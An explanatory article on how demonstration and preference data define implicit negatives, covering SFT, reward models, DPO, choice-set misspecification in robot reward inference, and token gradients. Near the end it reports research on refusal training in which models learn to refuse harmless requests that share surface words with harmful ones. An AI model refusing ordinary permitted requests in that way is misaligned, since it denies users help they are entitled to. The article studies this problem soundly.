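# Implicit negative classes in demonstration and preference data used to train AI systems

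## Demonstrations, preference pairs and what each counts as wrong

AI developers teach their systems how to behave partly through two main kinds of example. A *demonstration* is an example of behaviour the system should imitate, such as a written answer to a question or the path along which a person guides a robot arm. A *preference pair* consists of two outputs for the same prompt (the question or instruction given to the system), one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A demonstration comes with no bad example and a preference pair comes with only one, so neither specifies everything that would count as wrong. Training still has to make some outputs less likely in order to make others more likely, so there is always a *negative class*, which is everything the training signal treats as worse than the positive example. An *implicit negative* is a member of that class that was supplied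 by the training method or an assumption rather than labelled by a person.

Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A good answer might be: "It's best to avoid ibuprofen, because together with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice for an occasional headache, but please check the dose with your pharmacist." To build a preference pair from this answer, a developer needs a worse answer to compare it with, and has several to choose from.

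Suppose two candidate answers give the same correct advice about warfarin at the same length, but one includes a sneer at patients who can't be bothered to read the leaflet. The answers differ only in tone, so preferring the polite one trains the model to be polite but teaches it nothing about warfarin.

If the rejected response is instead as courteous and long as the preferred one but assures the patient that ibuprofen is fine, the pair can teach accuracy. But a system that learned only to warn people against ibuprofen would fit this one pair equally well.

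The short version is "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol." Nothing in it is wrong. A labeller may pick the long answer anyway, perhaps for the advice about the dose, but the most conspicuous difference between the two is length. A system trained on many such pairs can learn to write long answers whether or not anyone wanted that. Length is then a *spurious feature*, a property that predicts the label but is not what the label was meant to reward.

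The good answer is the same, word for word, in all three pairs. What it teaches depends on its partner.

Unlike in these examples, the two answers in a real preference pair can differ in several ways at once. A rude answer may also be short, and a false one may come from a weaker model with different formatting habits. The system may learn any of these differences. If a developer instead trains on the good answer alone, the negative class is every other possible answer, including the short correct one.

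### Training on demonstrations

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of given answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT as the first step in building InstructGPT, the model whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts.

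The quantity that SFT tries to make small, its loss, is

> SFT loss = −log π(y | x), averaged over all demonstrations

Here x is the prompt, y is the demonstrated answer, π is the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model replies to x with exactly y. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss small when the probability is high. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss towards zero.

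Raising the probability of y lowers the total probability of all other answers, because the probabilities add up to one. This happens even though the formula has no term for wrong answers, and the formula does not distinguish between a rude answer, a false answer and a short correct one.

SFT does not need bad examples, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also called the RLHF Book). Lambert uses *contrastive* only for a loss computed by comparing two or more examples, whereas the SFT loss is computed on each example separately. Preference training is contrastive in this sense.

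### From pairs to scores

Developers collect preferences because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the InstructGPT project, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Every two outputs in a ranking form a preference pair, so a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a model that scores outputs. Theirs was a language model with its last layer removed and replaced, so that it took in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number. The labellers never supplied such a number, only comparisons. The bridge between the two is a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

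> P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

P is the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one, and r is the score the reward model gives an answer to the prompt. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for the chosen answer gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log P, averaged over all the pairs, which pushes each chosen answer's score above that of the rejected answer.

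The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two ways of scoring predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting all scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero.

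A preference label therefore doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown but often not correct in any wider sense. The answers in a comparison may all be right or all be wrong, and a model can still learn from the label.

The same subtraction explains the three warfarin pairs. Suppose, much too simply, that a reward model computes

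> r = a × politeness + b × accuracy + c × length

and that training has to find the weights a, b and c. In the pair with the rude answer, accuracy and length are equal on both sides and drop out of r(chosen) − r(rejected). What remains is a times the gap in politeness. Training on that pair raises a and leaves b and c exactly where they were. With the false answer only b moves, and with the short answer only c does. A real reward model is a neural network, and its internal features overlap in ways that three tidy weights do not, so training on tone may well disturb its scores for accuracy. Still, whatever two answers have in common cannot help to tell them apart.

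Robots that learn from comparisons are in the same position. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a person compares two paths through a room, one over a rug and one around it, both ending at the goal. The robot can infer something about rugs from the person's choice, but nothing about the goal.

If a labeller rejects an answer for being rude, the training data usually records the rejection but not the reason. A reward model makes this problem worse by reducing all of an answer's qualities to a single score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that this score has to compress.

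### Preference training without a reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they usually use it for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO measures change against a *reference model*, a copy of the language model from before preference training.

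> DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ), averaged over all pairs

As before, x is the prompt and π is the model in training. π_ref is the fixed reference model. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since preference training began. The developer picks β (beta), which sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference model. A smaller β lets the trained model drift further.

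The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a substitution. In the reinforcement-learning version, the developer wants the highest average score minus β times a measure of drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about that problem: the best possible model is

> π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

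> r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is infeasible in practice because it requires summing over every answer the model could write. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, which the chosen and rejected answers share, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the DPO loss. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, with β times the log of the fraction as the score.

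Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both fractions equal one and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the two logarithms becomes log 4. The difference is also log 4 if the chosen answer falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. The loss is the same in both cases, so training can lower the loss while making the model less likely to write the answer that people chose.

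Unlike the SFT loss, this one does have a place for a wrong answer, and exactly one answer per pair fills it. If that answer is the rude one, the formula pushes down the rude answer relative to the good one and has no term at all for the false answer or the short one. Where the model ends up depends on both halves of the data, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

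### Three questions about any negative

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data has no labeled negatives. In a preference pair, the rejected response is labeled negative only relative to the other response. Many chat products also collect a thumbs-down on a single answer, which labels that answer as negative without pairing it with a positive one.

Statisticians study the unlabelled case as learning from positive and unlabelled data. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of a medical record, which lists the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. If diabetes is missing from the list, the patient may not have it, or may have it but never have gone to a doctor. Bekker and Davis call counting all the unlabelled examples as negative the "most simple, and most naive, assumption". Like the undiagnosed case of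 diabetes, the short correct answer about warfarin is a positive example. It is missing from the labelled positives because nobody happened to write it down.

In SFT, the training method supplies the negatives. When a robot learns from a demonstration, they often come from an assumption about what else the person could have done. In a preference pair, they usually come from a *generator*, a model that writes the chosen or the rejected answers in a dataset. In the standard DPO procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and a human then labels them. Some popular datasets instead pool answers from many models. A team that reuses such a dataset adopts someone else's choice of negatives, quite possibly without thinking of it as a choice.

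In a *controlled contrast*, someone has decided how the negative example differs from the positive one. Labelling alone does not achieve this. Lambert describes a simple procedure that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Every such pair is labelled, but the two answers may differ in any respect.

Lambert also describes a more deliberate method. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A model given the whole request writes the chosen poem, and the same model writes the rejected poem without the condition about the letter. This is closer to a controlled contrast, but Lambert notes that the rejected poem was also of lower quality, so the pair doesn't fully isolate the letter condition.

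An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, as the common kinds of training data show.

| Training data | Are negatives labelled? | Who or what supplies them? | Does anyone control the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, with SFT | No | The training method | No |
| Robot demonstrations, treated as choices | No | An assumption about the person's alternatives | Only by choosing the assumption |
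| Ranked outputs from a single model | Yes | That model | No, though both answers share a source |
| Top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one | Yes | Whichever models wrote the answers | No |
| Poem with and without a condition | Yes, by construction | The same model with a shorter prompt | Partly |
| Thumbs-down on one answer | Yes | The model in use | No, there is no partner |

### What different fields call it

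"Implicit negative class" is a description, not an established term. A literature search for it will find little because each field has its own words for the parts of this idea.

Robotics researchers call the options they assume a person had when giving a demonstration or a label the *choice set*. Jeon and colleagues call the set explicit when the person sees two trajectories and picks one, and implicit when the person gives a demonstration. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) uses "misspecification" for a mismatch between the robot's version of the set and the one the person had in mind. Statisticians usually call examples that haven't been marked as positive *unlabelled*, and related work that uses only the positives is called "positive-only" or "one-class" learning.

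Language-model researchers mostly use the terms *rejected* or *dispreferred* answers, or just *negatives*. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) introduced the term *delta* for the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. For training without pairs, *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "negative tokens" for every token other than the one that comes next in the training text.

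Bekker and Davis use the word "negative" differently from Wu and colleagues. For Bekker and Davis, a patient is a negative if they do not have diabetes, whatever the record shows. Wu and colleagues treat a token as negative when the text continued with a different one, so a good synonym counts as negative just as gibberish does.

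## Demonstrations as choices from an assumed set of alternatives

Correct examples alone often cannot determine what a learner should do, because a narrow rule and a broad one may both fit all of them. Suppose every demonstration shows a person carrying a full cup slowly. The person may want the robot to carry only full cups slowly, or to carry everything slowly, and more demonstrations with full cups will not show which.

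### What correct examples leave open

In 1967 the learning theorist E. Mark Gold proved that for some families of languages, no learner can work out the right one from correct sentences alone. A language is defined as a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language, in any order and with repeats allowed, that includes every sentence at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. To learn the family, it has to succeed for every language in the family and every possible order of the sentences.

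Whole numbers can stand in for the sentences. Suppose the family contains "the numbers up to 1", "the numbers up to 2" and so on without end, plus "all whole numbers". A cautious learner guesses that the limit is the largest number it has seen. If there is a limit, this learner eventually finds it, but if the answer is "all whole numbers", it keeps raising its guess forever. A bolder learner might guess "all whole numbers" once it has seen 40. If the limit is 40, every later example also fits that wrong guess, so the learner never gets evidence against it.

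*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives an argument that defeats every other strategy too. An adversary shows the number 1 until the learner guesses "up to 1", then adds 2 until it guesses "up to 2", and so on. If the learner always follows, it receives a valid sequence for "all whole numbers" but never stops changing its guess. If it stops following at some limit, the adversary keeps showing only numbers up to that limit, and the learner never guesses the correct set.

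Examples labelled wrong remove the difficulty. If the learner eventually sees every whole number with a label, it can guess "all whole numbers" until it sees one labelled wrong, and from then on guess that the upper limit is the largest number labelled right so far.

The theorem covers learners with built-in preferences, such as for simple rules, and learners that notice when an expected sentence doesn't appear. But as Johnson also points out, Gold's standard of success is strange. The learner must succeed on every logically possible sequence, including perverse ones that no child would hear, and has no deadline. Johnson concludes that the theorem has little bearing on how children learn, and the same caution applies to robots with cooperative teachers.

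In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied Gold's framework to false statements by language models. Their detector receives true statements, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually settle whether the model ever produces a false one. They proved that a detector can do this only if it could also identify the full set of truths in Gold's sense, which is impossible for most families of candidate sets. If the detector instead sees all statements, each labelled true or false, it can always succeed eventually. Karbasi and colleagues interpret this result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but the connection is loose because a preference label only ranks two answers, and both may be false.

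### Learning from how the teacher chose

A helpful teacher avoids misleading examples, and a learner that knows how the teacher chooses examples can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose a person shows a household robot three dinner plates going into the dishwasher. The kitchen holds 100 items, ten of them dinner plates. If loading each item counts as one behaviour, the concept "only dinner plates" contains ten behaviours and "anything in the kitchen" contains 100.

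If the person drew each example at random from the permitted behaviours, with repeats allowed, the probability of these three demonstrations is

> (1/10)³ = 1 in 1,000 under "only dinner plates"
>
> (1/100)³ = 1 in 1,000,000 under "anything in the kitchen"

The demonstrations therefore favour the narrow concept by 1,000 to 1. Cognitive scientists call this the *size principle*. Among concepts that fit all the examples, the smaller ones have an advantage that grows exponentially with the number of examples. A robot that began by thinking the broad rule 50 times as likely would now think the narrow one 20 times as likely. The 90 items that the person never showed have become implicit negatives.

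But the person may have just been clearing the table after dinner and picked up plates for reasons unrelated to the rule. Then both concepts predict the three demonstrations equally well, and the ratio is 1 to 1. Because the demonstrations are identical in the two cases, the robot cannot use them to tell which case it is in.

Knowing that chance played some part is also not enough. Karbasi and colleagues state that their impossibility result carries over to randomly generated data. To apply the size principle, the learner must know the rule by which the teacher draws examples, which here is that every permitted behaviour is equally likely.

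Teacher and learner can also agree in advance on how the learner will break ties. Suppose every speed up to some limit is allowed. Without an agreement, no finite number of examples identifies the limit exactly, because even an example of a forbidden speed just above it leaves room for a slightly higher limit. If both know that the learner always picks the lowest limit that fits, one example at exactly the limit is enough. Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, prove this for intervals of numbers and show more generally that teaching by positive examples alone requires a learner that prefers smaller concepts to larger ones containing them. In practice, the person giving the examples may not know about the agreement. If a driver cruises at 30 where the limit is 50, the learner will settle on 30.

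People do not reliably follow the size principle. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when the experiment made explicit that the examples came from the concept, but still not consistently.

### From a choice to a reward

Roboticists usually assume instead that the person chose the demonstration from a set of things they could have done. Jeon and colleagues call this *reward-rational implicit choice* and apply it to many kinds of human behaviour. The aim is to infer a reward function, r, which gives each trajectory (a course of robot behaviour from start to finish) a number for how much the person likes it.

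The method starts with the choice set, C. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have shown. If someone presses the robot's off switch, C has two members: pressing the switch and doing nothing.

A *grounding function* then turns each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function can score only trajectories, not button presses. Pressing the switch becomes "carry on up to this moment, then stand still", and doing nothing becomes "carry on as planned". A demonstration is already a trajectory, so the grounding function leaves it unchanged.

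The next ingredient is a model of how people choose. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better options exponentially more likely:

> P(c | r, C) = e^( β r(c) ) / sum of e^( β r(c′) ) over every option c′ in C

Here c is the option the person chose, and r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that the grounding function assigns to it. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option and is unrelated to the β in DPO. At β = 0, the person picks at random. When C has only two members and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

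Finally the robot updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

> P(r | c) is proportional to P(c | r, C) × P(r)

P(r) is how plausible the robot found a reward function before the choice, and P(r | c) is how plausible it finds it afterwards.

The negative class enters the Boltzmann formula through the denominator, which sums over C. The logarithm of the formula is β r(c) minus the logarithm of that sum, so a reward function fits the choice better if it gives a high reward to what the person did and low rewards to everything else in C. Lowering an alternative's reward improves the fit most when the model assigns that alternative a high probability. A trajectory outside C does not appear in the formula, so the demonstration provides no direct evidence about it.

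Interpreting behaviour as a choice from a set of alternatives can work better than interpreting it literally. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so. If the assumed choice set includes that instruction, the robot can infer that someone who didn't choose it wants something else.

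### All possible paths

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour, a well-known choice for C is all feasible paths. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) use it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They score each path by a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over paths match the average features of the demonstrations, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preferences. The result is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1 and every feasible path in the denominator.

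To find the weights, the method compares the demonstrations with the paths the model currently predicts. If taxi drivers average ten miles of motorway per trip and the model's predicted paths average six, the method raises the weight on motorway miles. The negatives are thus the model's own predictions, as in later methods where language models learn from their own outputs.

Ziebart and colleagues collected location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. When the model was given the start and end of a trip not used in training, its most likely route shared 79% of the distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72% for the fastest route by expected travel time and about 78% for the best competing learning method.

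In this experiment, however, Ziebart and colleagues restricted the denominator from all feasible paths to a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", to save computing time and limit routes that go round in circles. The restriction seems sensible, since taxi drivers don't consider circling a block repeatedly, but it means that even the best-known method for using every alternative relied, in its main test, on someone's judgement about which alternatives to include. The experiment did not measure how much that judgement affected the results.

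### When the assumed set is wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, illustrates the danger with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

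Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Say the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the shopper likes flashy packaging, so that the flashy packet is worth 1 and the dull one 0, or the shopper likes dull packaging and the values are the other way round. Let β be 1. With both packets in the choice set,

> P(buys flashy | likes flashy) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73
>
> P(buys flashy | likes dull) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

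and the robot's belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging rises from 50% to 73%. With only the flashy packet in the set, the numerator and the denominator are equal, both probabilities are 1, and the belief stays at 50%. That is the right answer, because the shopper never compared anything. More data makes the mistake worse. If the shopper overlooks the dull packet on five trips in a row, the robot that assumes two packets ends up more than 99% sure.

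Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by two properties. The first is whether the truly best option across both sets was available to the person (class A) or existed only in the robot's assumed set (class B). The second is whether the assumed set omits some real options (1), includes them all and adds others (2), or omits some and adds others (3). There is no class B1, because an assumed set that only omits options cannot contain a best option that the person lacked. Freedman and colleagues also set aside cases where the person does something outside the assumed set, which the robot can detect by itself and handle by falling back on some safe behaviour.

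To compare the classes, Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in one corner and earns 2 points for reaching the opposite corner. Some squares contain lava, and every step reduces the reward. The robot is given the value of the goal but must infer the weights on lava and time from a single demonstration. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, 24 pairs in all, with one real set and one assumed set in each pair. A simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in the real set. The robot then inferred the weights twice, once with each set, and planned a route from each result. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost by planning from the assumed set instead of the real one. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

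| Class | Best option open to the person? | Assumed set compared with the real one | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves options out | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds others | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

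The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set usually did the robot no harm. The high mean in B3, 2.06, comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the class's mean. With only 24 runs and so much spread, the mean is a very rough estimate, though the mechanism behind it is clear.

In a B3 disaster, the person has only bad options, say two long routes through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set leaves out the worse route and adds several that are shorter and have less lava. The person's pick is now the worst trajectory in the assumed set, so the robot can explain it only by inferring that the person prefers long routes through lava, the opposite of their actual preference. This cannot happen in B2 if the person had a real choice, because the assumed set then still contains the option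 the person rejected.

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this kind of cancellation holds in general. Suppose a robot reasoning from a small set S earns 5 points and one reasoning from a larger set L earns 3. The best option is in both sets, so the person gives the same demonstration either way. If the person had S and the robot assumes L, regret is 5 − 3 = 2. If the person had L and the robot assumes S, regret is 3 − 5 = −2. When both situations are equally likely, the average is zero. The proof depends on the two being equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real mistakes. For example, if a robot's designers always assume that people notice every option, the robot makes the same mistake every time.

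### Whether a larger set is safer

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Mean regret in A2 was slightly negative.

Their own illustrations count against this advice. The assumed set is too large in the peanut example and in a fifth grid, which they built to imitate a realistic human habit. In that grid, the simulated person considers only trajectories that end at the goal, since people think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot assumes the person also considered one other trajectory, which avoids the lava altogether but does not end at the goal. The person's best available demonstration is long and crosses lava, so the robot infers that the person rejected the lava-free trajectory, and it forms badly wrong beliefs about the reward. This one extra option led to a regret of 0.67, nearly three times the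 B2 average.

Adding options guarantees only that the assumed set covers the real one. Whether the error is then A2 or B2 depends on whether the person had access to the best option in the enlarged set, and the more options the robot adds, the more likely the best one is something the person never considered. The apparent benefit of A2 is also too small to rely on, at 0.04 points with a standard deviation of 0.49. A large set probably protects well against learning the reverse of what someone wants, but it regularly causes smaller errors, in which the robot treats things people overlooked, or couldn't do, as things they rejected.

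How often each error occurs outside a grid is unknown. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic and that they would need to test more complex environments. Their simulated people also always choose the best option available to them, unlike real people.

### Near-duplicate alternatives

Even a set containing exactly the options a person had can give misleading predictions, because the Boltzmann formula ignores how similar the options are. If there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the formula gives each a probability of 50%. If two more equally good paths are added on the right, barely different from the one already there, each path gets 25%, so the predicted chance that the person goes left falls from 50% to 25%.

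Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this matters especially for robots, because physical movements form a continuum. A trajectory through open space has many near-copies, while one through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few.

Their repair divides each option's weight by how crowded its surroundings are:

> P(path) is proportional to e^( r(path) ) / (total similarity of this path to all paths in the set)

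In the example, the left path resembles only itself, so its total similarity is 1. If the three right-hand paths are practically identical, each has a total of 3. The weights are then 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the chance of going left returns to 50%.

To test whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a small map. With one good path on each side, 47.5% chose left. Other participants saw the same map with two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them chose left. For that map, the Boltzmann model had predicted 23% and the repaired model 47.5%. Only 37 people saw the second map, so the result is enough to rule out the Boltzmann prediction but not to show that the repaired one is exactly right.

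The result also suggests a possible objection to an argument by Ziebart and colleagues. In one of their examples, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. They object to models that compare only the next turn, because such models give the two overlapping routes a probability of 25% each and the third route 50%. Their own method gives each route a third. But if travellers think of the overlapping routes as variants of one route, the uneven split may be closer to what people do.

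Crowding distorts what a robot learns as well as what it predicts. The robot learns too little from a demonstration with many near-copies, because they fill the denominator with alternatives that are almost as good, and too much from a demonstration in a sparse region. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping it away from a laptop. Such an arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so engineers put a random sample of them in the denominator. For the laptop task, the robot's conclusions from one demonstration varied less from sample to sample under the repaired model than under the original when the samples had 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared with 300 or 1,000.

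When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard model gave the more consistent conclusions. Their explanation is that a dozen demonstrations are likely to include a few in sparse regions, and that these few dominate the result whichever sample is in the denominator. Consistent conclusions are not necessarily accurate, and nobody knew the true rewards for the robot arm, so we cannot tell from the experiment which model was right. Someone must also decide which features make two trajectories similar, so the repair replaces one assumption about the alternatives with another.

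### Asking about the alternatives

A robot can avoid some of this guesswork by asking a person to compare two trajectories, because the choice set is then the two trajectories shown. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that requested whichever kind of feedback it expected to learn the most from. Demonstrations were the best request early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. However, the calculation assumes that the choice set behind a demonstration is known. If it also allowed for errors in that set, comparisons would presumably become the better request sooner.

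They also propose treating the type of feedback as a choice. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm or told it what to do reveals that stopping it seemed better. The robot learns more from the same event, but only if the person knew about the other options, so this adds another assumed choice set.

Showing a person two options does not guarantee that they weigh both, either. The shopper's two packets were on the same shelf, and people who label answers for language models are also subject to context effects. Freedman and colleagues suggest, as future work, that robots look for choices that seem implausible given the assumed set and then check the set with the person. In the peanut example, the robot would only need to ask whether the shopper had seen the other packet.

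## Supervised fine-tuning: every other continuation counts as wrong

In SFT, a language model has the same alternatives at every step, all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the loss determines how strongly training pushes each of them down. Designers therefore don't have to assume a set of alternatives, as they do when a robot learns from a demonstration.

### The push on each token

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

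> p_j = e^(z_j) / sum of e^(z_i) over every token i

Here z_j is the logit of token j and p_j is its probability. If the demonstration continues with token k, the loss at that position is

> −log p_k = −z_k + log( sum of e^(z_i) over every token i )

The effect on token j comes from differentiating this with respect to z_j. The term −z_k contributes −1 if j is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the sum contributes e^(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j again. So

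> gradient on z_j = p_j − 1[j = k]

where 1[j = k] is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. The demonstrated token goes up, and every other token goes down in proportion to the probability it has now.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the demonstrated answer begins with "Paris". The model's three likely openings are currently "Paris", "It" and "Lyon". "It" would have led to "It is Paris", which is just as good as the demonstrated answer, and "Lyon" is false.

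| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (demonstrated) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.741 |
| It | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.184 |
| Lyon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

The last column assumes a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits. Real training changes the model's parameters instead, which affects many prompts at once, but the directions are the same. Training pushes the harmless alternative, "It", down three times as hard as the false one, "Lyon", so "It" goes from three times as likely as "Lyon" to about two and a half times as likely.

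The loss does not require a judgement that the token "It" is bad. Wu and colleagues show that the loss is equivalent to a reward scheme in which the demonstrated token earns a positive reward and every other token earns zero rather than a penalty.

The damage also depends on what else is in the data. Averaged over many demonstrations of the same prompt, the loss gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability minus the share of demonstrations that use it. If 30% of the people writing answers start with "It", the updates cancel out when the probability of "It" is 0.3, while the probability of "Lyon", which nobody writes, keeps falling. SFT therefore separates harmless continuations from false ones when a prompt has enough varied answers, but with one answer per prompt it can do so only through what the model generalizes from other prompts.

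Another remedy is to change the target. *SNCE* (2026) does this for models that build images from a fixed set of visual tokens, where the same gradient applies. Tokens that would look almost identical to the demonstrated one in the image often have high probabilities, so the standard loss penalises them most. SNCE spreads the target over the demonstrated token and its near neighbours. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes a more general version for language models, which mixes the demonstrated token with a second distribution over tokens. Whoever sets that distribution could give "It" a target of 0.3 and "Lyon" a target of zero, but they would have to know which continuations are acceptable. Word similarity is a poor guide here, since "Lyon" is probably closer to "Paris" than "It" is by most measures.

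Maths problems have checkable answers, so researchers can test whether other continuations actually lead to errors. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with correct solutions to school maths problems. At each token, they swapped in one of the model's next most likely choices, let the model finish the solution, and checked the final answer. They called a token critical if every swap they tried led to a wrong answer. They then trained only on the critical tokens, which made up less than 12% of the total.

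On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across eleven maths benchmarks was 48.3% before training, 52.8% after ordinary SFT and 59.2% after training on critical tokens alone. Part of that gain may come from training on fewer tokens, because training on the same number of tokens, chosen by the model's uncertainty, gave 55.4%. The advantage over SFT was only 0.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, but training on critical tokens beat ordinary SFT on all five models, which suggests that lowering the probability of harmless alternatives reduces accuracy. The method needs answers that a program can check, so it would not help with the warfarin question.

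### What the answer was an example of

SFT defines a complete negative class for tokens but not for behaviours. The loss gives every token in the vocabulary a push of known size, regardless of its meaning. The good answer about warfarin is polite, accurate, two sentences long, and a warning. Training makes all of its tokens more likely, but nothing in the loss marks which of these properties the model should learn. If the next patient asks about two drugs that are safe together, one model might give an accurate answer and another might give a second warning, and both would fit the demonstration.

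Kim and Kim (2026) tested this on demonstrations of refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*. Refusals usually contain a stock statement that the model can't help and a rationale explaining why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim found that the stock statements led models to rely on superficial cues in the prompt. Models trained on the rationales alone refused fewer harmless requests, at a comparable level of safety. A stock refusal fits any prompt, so a model can learn to produce it without learning what was wrong with the request, whereas a rationale has to mention the harm.

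### Refusals and harmless look-alikes

A dataset also leaves prompts out. If every refusal in it answers a harmful prompt, harmless prompts that share the same words have no label. Kim and Kim give the example of asking how to shoot someone and asking where to shoot a good photo. A dataset with only the first question fits both "refuse requests to hurt people" and "refuse requests containing the word shoot."

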